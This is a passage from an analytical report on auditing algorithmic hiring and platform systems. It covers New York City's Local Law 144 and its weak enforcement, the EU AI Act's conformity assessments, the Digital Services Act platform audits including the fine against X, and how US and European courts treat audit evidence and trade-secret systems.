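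The interviewees also disagreed about what independence required. Some sold advice along with audits, while others thought an auditor should only assess. US law bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no such ban. Some companies did early audits in-house, arguing that another department of the same company was independent. That argument looks plainly wrong, because the rules disqualify anyone with an employment relationship with the employer.

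Auditors would gain business from a broader law, so their complaints about its scope deserve some caution. Their disclosure that some auditors were guessing applicants' ethnicity is more credible, because they had much less to gain from it.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received very few, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko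 and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells hiring-tool audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Even a perfect helpline would probably receive few complaints, because applicants who see no notice rarely know that a tool scored them, let alone how much weight the recruiters gave the score.

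The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Several of these potential violations could involve the same company. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for the review or asked the city's technology office for help. Its review also could not catch employers that had posted nothing, because the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits.

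In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of them will see little evidence. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to explain how to complain, track complaints properly, consult the technology office and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those refusals limit the value of the changes it accepted, because better complaint handling achieves little when hardly anyone complains.

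Little seems to have changed in 2026. As of August, the official page on the law, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no new rule or enforcement action, and its only events were from May 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) did call for a study and a published report on how such tools affect employees.

### Why the law fell short

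The law's narrow scope is part of the problem. Its audits cover race and sex but not age or disability, so the retailer could comply while its tool marked down every applicant over 50. The law also exempts tools that are given less weight than another criterion, although a score with a modest influence on thousands of decisions can still affect many people. Only the city can fix these gaps, by rewriting the law's definitions.

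Even where the definitions are adequate, an employer can wrongly decide that its tool is exempt, and nobody is likely to check. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Some employers would then have to audit tools that barely affect their decisions, but that seems worth accepting because outsiders could much more easily establish which employers had failed to comply.

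An audit can follow the rules on medians, pooled data and missing applicants and still reveal little about how an employer's tool treats people. More inspections would not fix this, because the metrics are weak. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores and publish how much uncertainty missing data creates.

Weak enforcement explains why so many faults in the published audits went unnoticed. The department could have checked most of the 17 potential violations by using documents it already had or asking colleagues for help. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the department before using a tool, and that the department publish all the audits in one place. This would be cheap and would stop employers from quietly replacing old results.

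Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed without knowing how many employers the law covers. Employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them probably contributed the most, because it also weakens enforcement. An inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website still has to establish how much weight recruiters gave the tool's score before the city can impose a fine. The department has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which should help once it decides to investigate an employer.

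Wright and colleagues think that adding a pass mark, even an arbitrary one, would improve the law. A pass mark would attach consequences to the audit, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to choose favourable data or declare themselves exempt. The city would therefore need to limit that discretion and improve enforcement first.

### What the law achieved

The law's publication requirement gave outsiders evidence they could not otherwise have seen, including evidence of the random test data and the missing applicants. Gerchick and colleagues turned the 116 audits into an open dataset, which other researchers can use to compare tools and auditors.

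The law also changed what some companies did. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to document their systems and had given staff a reason to discuss how the company used AI. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

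None of this shows that hiring became fairer. An employer that gives up its tool goes back to human recruiters, who may be more biased, and the law does not require anyone to measure bias in their decisions. Connecticut drew on the city's law for rules that take effect in October 2027, but, as the Washington Legal Foundation explains, those rules require employers to tell people about automated tools, not to have the tools audited.

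## How the European Union checks AI systems and platforms

New York City makes employers pay an outsider to audit their hiring tools. Under the European Union's AI Act, the vendor of such a tool will assess the tool without an outside auditor, and public authorities may inspect it afterwards. The EU does require yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms and search engines under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The platforms have published two rounds of reports and part of a third, while most of the AI Act's checks have not begun, so there is far more evidence about the DSA audits.

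### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who carries out the assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and courts | The provider |
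| Biometric systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd or infer emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, which may be a notified body |

The vendor of the hiring tool would follow a procedure called internal control, described on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page. The vendor checks that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. If the tool has an impact ratio of 0.6, the vendor decides whether that is acceptable under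 the Act, and no outsider has to see the figure before the first sale.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines a provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and keeps monitoring the quality system. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. The provider may choose any notified body, so it can look for a lenient one. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority does the assessment instead.

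The Commission can extend mandatory outside assessment to hiring tools and the other systems that providers now assess themselves. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies, the outside assessors, have enough capacity.

### What a harmonised standard changes

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which makes an inspector's job harder. Suppose a standard specifies how to measure a hiring tool's error rates, and the vendor follows it. An inspector who doubts the tool's accuracy would have to show that the vendor misapplied the standard or that the standard does not cover the problem. Without a standard, the vendor would have to justify its own choice of tests.

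The presumption of conformity means that honest vendors don't have to argue every point from scratch, but it also reduces outside checking of biometric systems. The provider of a facial recognition system has to use a notified body until a harmonised standard or a substitute exists. After that, a provider that applies the standard or substitute in full can do the assessment itself. Self-assessment would be reasonable if the standard left little to judgement, but providers will probably still choose many of the thresholds themselves.

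### What inspectors can demand

Market surveillance authorities are public bodies that check products already on sale. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation and the data the provider used to train and test it. According to activeMind.legal, they can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have found tests based on the provider's documents and data insufficient. They can also order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. Equality bodies can obtain documents through these authorities, which could help rejected job applicants who have no right to the documents themselves.

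The AI Office, part of the Commission, directly supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and any AI within a very large platform or search engine. If Google sold a hiring tool based on its Gemini model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a small vendor's tool based on the same model.

The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744 sets out the AI Office's powers. The Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to a system. They can also appoint independent auditors, so the company would not choose who audits it.

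### What changed in July 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) explains that the harmonised standards would not be ready in time. The regulation also cites delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The Act no longer directly covers AI in machinery, and the Commission will write equivalent rules under the machinery law.

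Systems already on sale are exempt for longer. If a vendor first sells its hiring tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once the vendor significantly changes the design. Until then, the vendor can keep selling the tool to new customers. A retailer could therefore lawfully use a tool in 2030 that nobody, including the vendor, has assessed. Frequent updates will probably end this exemption for many tools, but vendors have a reason to call their updates minor. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

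The regulation also tries to increase the number of notified bodies. An organisation that wants to assess both medical devices and the AI inside them can make a single application where the product law provides for it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. It must state which kinds of AI it can assess, using a new list of codes that separates, for example, image processing from generative AI. This should stop a body that understands only older software from assessing an AI agent.

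Bodies that already assess products may temporarily assess the AI in them if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, this power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules take effect. Unless authorities process the applications quickly, there could be too few assessors when manufacturers need them.

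The Commission now selects the notified body for systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment. The provider still pays the body directly, but cannot replace it with a more lenient one. This is the part of the Act most similar to the random assignment in Gujarat, although it will probably cover few systems, mostly biometric ones.

### Whether later inspection is enough

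Supporters of self-assessment can argue that the provider knows its system best and that compulsory outside assessment would create long queues. They can also say that a provider must keep its evidence for ten years, so an inspector can catch a false assessment long after the sale. The EU database will give inspectors a list of systems, which New York's regulator never had. According to Freshfields, it will include systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement to register these systems, but legislators kept it.

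The argument depends on how often authorities inspect. The Act caps fines for most breaches at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and for small companies the lower figure applies. A vendor with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000. Suppose authorities inspect 2 per cent of hiring tools a year and always detect a false assessment. The vendor's expected fine is

0.02 × €300,000 = €6,000 a year

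If proper bias testing costs €40,000 a year and the fine is €300,000, fines alone make testing worthwhile only if the chance of inspection is above about 13 per cent (40,000 / 300,000). A vendor could also lose customers or have to withdraw the tool, which strengthens the deterrent. But the Act sets no minimum rate of inspection, and national authorities have been slow to start work.

Complaints are unlikely to reveal the faults that self-assessment misses, given how few New York's regulator received. Self-assessment could be adequate for faults that users notice quickly, such as a system that keeps crashing. For hiring tools, it will be adequate only if authorities pick some at random and recompute the results, much as engineering colleges remeasured emissions at randomly chosen factories in Gujarat.

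### Outside evaluators of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Under Osborne Clarke's text of Article 55, providers must evaluate these models and test them against attack. The article does not require outsiders to do either.

The Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary document, in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to testing by their own staff. They can skip the external testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The company itself judges whether the first exception applies. The second is understandable because so few people can do the work, but it means that the shortage of evaluators weakens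 the commitment.

A favourable external evaluation has limited legal force. Companies may use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity. The July 2026 changes also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and make it generally valid across the EU. A company that does not sign the code must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. The AI Office can therefore accept an outside evaluator's findings, ignore them or run its own tests.

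### How a platform audit works

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to this group, as a search engine, in August 2026. The companies that run these services must assess the services' "systemic risks" each year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and take steps to reduce them.

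Article 37 also requires them to commission an independent audit at least once a year. The platform picks and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months. The same firm can audit a platform for up to ten years. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor has to reach a reasonable level of assurance. This is the more demanding of the two levels that accountants use.

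The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is not positive, the report must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The platform then has a month to write an implementation report, in which it can refuse a recommendation if it explains why. Within three months of receiving the audit, it must publish both reports along with its risk assessment. It may redact confidential material, but the Commission gets the complete version, unlike officials in Illinois.

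### What the audits found

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts negative opinions for 18 of the 19 platforms. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) compares these opinions with the second round. All three authors work for KPMG, which also audits platforms.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
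| Platforms with a published audit | 19 | 21 of 23 |
| Negative overall | 18 | 19 |
| Not negative overall | Wikipedia | Stripchat, Snapchat |
| Individual duties rated positive | 72 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Positive with comments | 17 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Negative | 11 per cent | 6 per cent |

Nearly every platform failed overall because a single negative finding is enough to fail. The ratings for individual duties are therefore more informative. In the second round, platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it. KPMG found that nine of the 21 audit reports (43 per cent) were negative on this duty.

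Gjorgjiev and colleagues see "measurable improvements in compliance" between the rounds, but the figures are weaker evidence of that than they look. Each year's percentages add up to 100, so they apparently leave out duties on which an auditor declined to give a conclusion. If an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with no conclusion, the negative share falls even if the platform has not changed. Four platforms also published audits for the first time in 2025, so the rounds do not cover the same set of platforms.

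Auditors judged platforms much more favorably on systemic risk than on notices. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, wrote 17 of them. The table shows the auditors' conclusions on whether some of the best-known platforms had properly assessed and reduced systemic risks.

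| Auditor | Platform | Conclusion on systemic risk, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EY | YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat, Google Search | Positive or positive with comments |
| EY | Facebook, Instagram | None given |
| KPMG | TikTok, AliExpress | None given |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Booking.com | Positive or positive with comments |
| FTI Consulting | X | Negative on two central duties |

The Commission was investigating all four platforms that received no conclusion. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties for this reason, and that KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Holznagel argues that the law does not allow this. The auditors' reasoning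 would also justify withholding any conclusion, since someone else might always have more evidence. An auditor could instead state what it had examined and what it concluded from that.

The positive conclusions have problems too. For Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions of vague terms. Under its contract, EY would not give "opinions of legal interpretation". For example, the law requires platforms to act on users' complaints without undue delay, which Meta defined as 72 hours for Facebook. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The audit therefore checked whether Meta had met a standard that Meta had set, much like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

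Auditors also did little testing of their own. In one test, EY looked at a single report of illegal content and confirmed that Facebook had sent a receipt. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of platforms' algorithms. Those include the recommender systems that choose what people see, which are a large part of the reason for worrying about systemic risk.

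### X and its two auditors

FTI Consulting did give conclusions about X, even though the Commission had opened an investigation in December 2023. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. X's policy was to leave some borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. It treated this policy purely as a way to reduce risk, and FTI thought it should also have examined whether the policy created risks.

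X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for its next audit, which covered August 2024 to June 2025. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation (X, 2025).

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) summarizes the breaches: X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and lacked transparency, and the company obstructed researchers who wanted public data. X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to remedy the other breaches, according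 to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

The decision does not show whether FTI was right about systemic risk, because the Commission was still investigating those duties when it imposed the fine. BDO's audit did not help with the three duties in the decision, since they had been under investigation since 2023. The Commission also did not need a published audit to build its case. PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* dates the Commission's preliminary findings to 12 July 2024, more than four months before the deadline for publishing the first audits.

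Other cases show the same gap. KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's advertising archive in the first round, and the Commission later secured binding commitments from the company on advertising transparency. KPMG also gave no conclusion on AliExpress's handling of systemic risk, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

### Whether regulators can use paid audits

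Regulators can use these audits to check routine duties. Nine negative opinions on the same kind of notice give the Commission a good reason to look at how platforms write those notices. The reports also reveal companies' internal definitions, such as Facebook's 72 hours, which a regulator can challenge. FTI's report on X also provides useful leads, including a document that X said it had but did not produce.

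The audits are much less useful for judging whether a platform has done enough about systemic risk, which is where the Commission most needs help. Albert doubts that they currently add much there, partly because nobody has settled what "enough" means. The Commission could help by issuing more guidelines like those it published in July 2025 on protecting children. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their child protection measures with those guidelines, which gives auditors a firmer standard to judge against.

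Having platforms pay their auditors is clearly a risk, and X's change of auditor looks like an example. But of the 19 platforms in the first round, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second. Pornhub kept FTI after FTI gave it a negative opinion on protecting minors, and FTI gave it another in 2026. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push users towards less safe sites. An auditor can evidently stay critical and keep its client, but the criticism may change nothing until the regulator acts on it.

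Having the Commission choose the auditors would not fix everything, because those auditors could still follow the industry policy that led to the missing conclusions. The Commission could solve that problem more simply by stating that an investigation is no excuse for withholding a conclusion. As of December 2025, it had not formally addressed the question.

These weaknesses also matter for the AI Act. Regulation 2026/1744 makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI in very large platforms and search engines. The Commission can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so it may be unable to use the confidential parts of an audit in an AI Act case. OpenAI will have to commission yearly audits of ChatGPT's search service under the DSA. If its auditor also declines to give assurance on how the algorithms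 work, the audit will leave out most of what the AI Office would want to know.

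## How courts treat audit results

A regulator can treat an audit as a reason to ask more questions, but a court has to settle a dispute, and either party may want to use the audit as evidence. Suppose a woman rejected by the retailer's hiring tool sues the retailer. She could use last year's audit to prove that the tool advanced fewer women than men. The retailer could use the same audit to prove that it took care by hiring an outside auditor. She could reply that the retailer had known about the impact ratio of 0.6 for a year and changed nothing. If the auditor had wrongly reported a ratio of 0.9, she might sue the auditor instead. Courts apply different rules to each of these uses, so an audit that helps a party on one point may be worthless to it on another.

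### Proving what a system did

In an American federal court, an audit report is normally hearsay if a party offers it to prove that its contents are true. There is an exception for the findings of legally authorised government investigations, at least in civil cases, but if a private firm produced the report, its author usually has to testify.

The auditor would testify as an expert under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the auditor must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the facts of the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control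 its use, and how widely the field accepts it.

An auditor who recomputed selection rates from the retailer's complete logs should easily meet these conditions. If most applicants had not stated their sex, the retailer's lawyers could argue that the data was insufficient. To comply with New York's Local Law 144, some employers published audits that used random scores for imaginary applicants. Those audits would almost certainly fail to meet the conditions, because the scores were unrelated to how the tool treated anyone.

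Poor records can also discredit an expert's testimony. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert witness in a New York court had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check a damages calculation, but could not remember the prompt or say which sources Copilot had used. The judge asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different figures. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

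Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but not when a non-expert does. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition match after only pressing a button. The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. A party offering AI output without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability tests if the same output would count as expert testimony coming from a person.

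The latest draft would still normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether the training data suits the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and what records the system keeps or deletes. They would also consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. An independent audit could therefore help get a system's output admitted, but a confidential audit would help less because the opposing party could not examine it.

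Proposed Rule 707 does not bind any court yet and may never do so. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After mixed public comments, the committee revised the rule in May 2026 but decided not to send it out for the further comment it would need. At that point, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee met again on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

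Some commentators told the committee that there was nothing to fix yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes a different solution, preferred by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, which is to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. A police officer could then not simply tell a jury that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay fits, because the rule exists to let parties cross-examine whoever made a statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach would block the officer's testimony, but it would not help a judge decide whether a facial recognition system works. Reliability tests would, and they also give companies a reason to have their systems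 audited properly.

### Proving that a company took care

A company that commissioned a serious audit and fixed the problems it found has a good argument that it behaved responsibly. Some states now write this argument into law. California's employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. They direct courts to the quality, recency and scope of the testing, the results, and the employer's response. If the retailer ignored an audit that found a ratio of 0.6, it could not expect much credit for the audit under these rules.

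Texas offers more protection. Under its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can escape liability if it discovered its own violation through testing, such as red teaming. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar one. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, but the defence depends more on how the company found the violation than on how good its testing was. It applies only to lawsuits by the state attorney general, so it would not protect the retailer against a job applicant suing under federal discrimination law.

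California's SB 813, as enacted, treats audits as relevant but not conclusive in injury cases. In Connecticut, employers have been barred since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). That bar does not by itself make an employer's bias testing irrelevant.

Courts have good reason not to treat an audit as a complete defence, especially if industry wrote the criteria. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs lacked them at the time, but the court said a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might likewise show that a vendor followed accepted practice without showing that the practice was good enough.

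### Proving that a company knew, and the problem of privilege

An unfavourable audit can hurt a company in court because it can show that the company knew about a problem. Under federal age discrimination law, for example, an employer can owe double the lost pay if it knew, or recklessly disregarded, that it was breaking the law. Companies therefore often have lawyers direct their bias testing, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the results out of court. The privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice but normally not the underlying facts, and it is not always clear whether a test result counts as a communication or a fact.

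*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known American case on AI hiring tools. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use to sort applicants, discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not his prospective employer, but he argues that it is liable as the employers' agent. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court let the claims proceed in July 2024. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective action on the age claim.

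On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday's bias-testing data, testing code and test results were privileged. The plaintiffs had asked for Workday's internal data and audit documents, arguing that privilege covered only what people had said about the data. Workday replied that even the data was lawyers' work because its lawyers had had to curate it, according to an earlier order in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2025). Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge found the data privileged because the company's attorneys had curated it and used the results.

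Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its tests, according to an analysis by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reported by PYMNTS, so an expert could in principle run new tests. But the court held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data. Workday's contracts make the customers the owners of that data, so the court found that Workday did not control it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs would have to seek it from the employers, who number in the hundreds.

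On 10 November 2026, Workday cited gaps in the evidence when it opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that for most of them, there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

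Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report being rejected or hearing nothing both from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This proves little about bias, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Comparing rejection rates for older and younger applicants would be more useful, but these declarations do not provide those rates. Workday's point that each employer configured the features differently is stronger, because one audit of the software could not show what happened at every employer.

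Privilege is only one reason the plaintiffs lack evidence. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge said in January that there were signs their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The judge has also ruled against Workday on important points, keeping the claims under California law in the case in June and refusing in July to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring claims over unintended age bias.

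The usual defence of privilege is that a company will test its products more honestly if it does not have to hand the results to people suing it. A vendor that expects every bad figure to appear in a lawsuit may decide not to calculate those figures. But privilege can also make a test less useful, because engineers who cannot see it can hardly use it to fix the product. Workday restricted access to its bias testing, including the results, to people who needed it for legal advice.

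American courts have been sceptical of a wider privilege for companies' reviews of their own conduct. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews. The court doubted that disclosure would discourage such reviews, because companies have other good reasons to avoid accidents. The reasoning fits AI fairly well, since a hiring vendor also has another reason to audit its tools: its customers want to know whether they are biased.

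Privilege also restricts how companies can use their own audits. If Workday wanted to use its tests to show that it had taken care, it would generally have to give up privilege over them, and perhaps over related material that the court needed to judge them fairly. A careful company might avoid this by commissioning one audit for publication and another for its lawyers. Outsiders would then see the audit designed to reassure them and never learn that the other existed. Audits that the law requires companies to publish, like the Illinois reports, are much harder to hide, which is a good argument for making such audits compulsory.

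### When nobody can check the system

Sometimes no useful audit exists because a vendor or government will not let outsiders examine the system. Courts have not agreed on what the legal consequence should be.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge could consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing even though its maker kept the method secret. Eric Loomis, whose judge had considered such a score when sending him to prison, argued that the secrecy prevented anyone from challenging the score's scientific validity. The court found no violation of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, as long as judges observed certain limits. They may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. Judges must also receive written warnings,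 including that the method is secret and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

The court noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to produce his score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But Loomis could not tell from those inputs whether the program weighted them sensibly. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how far a judge should discount a particular score. Even ProPublica's error rates were for whole groups, so Loomis could not have used them to determine whether his own score was wrong.

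*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) had the opposite outcome. The district used scores from a private company's software to judge how much teachers had improved their pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its source code and other details secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. A federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this violated procedural due process. It held that without this information, teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores and so could lose their jobs by mistake.

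The court did not find that any score was wrong, and it rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scoring system was too irrational to be constitutional. It also did not order the company to reveal its secrets. It reasoned that if the district wanted to dismiss teachers based on secret scores, the remedy was to overturn that policy and keep the secrets protected. This seems a better answer than the one in *Loomis*, because a public body need not buy a tool whose decisions nobody can contest, even if the software company may keep its formula secret. The district settled later in 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

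The Dutch government lost a similar argument in 2020 over SyRI, a system that combined data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state did not disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and therefore had no binding effect. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on privacy, in particular because the system was not transparent and verifiable enough.

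The court could not check whether SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it did not find that the system had. The law also lacked safeguards that would have made up for the court's inability to check. An internal audit might have reassured ministers, but it would have done little for people who did not know that the system had flagged them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a middle position on trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that data protection law entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula is not enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how much the result would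 have changed with different data might be enough.

If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority. That body weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The court also held that national law cannot impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Judges already handle other confidential evidence this way, and the approach would suit audits well. The retailer's vendor could show a judge the full audit without revealing it to competitors. But the customer still depends on the judge's ability to understand the material, and many judges would need their own expert.

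### Suing the auditor

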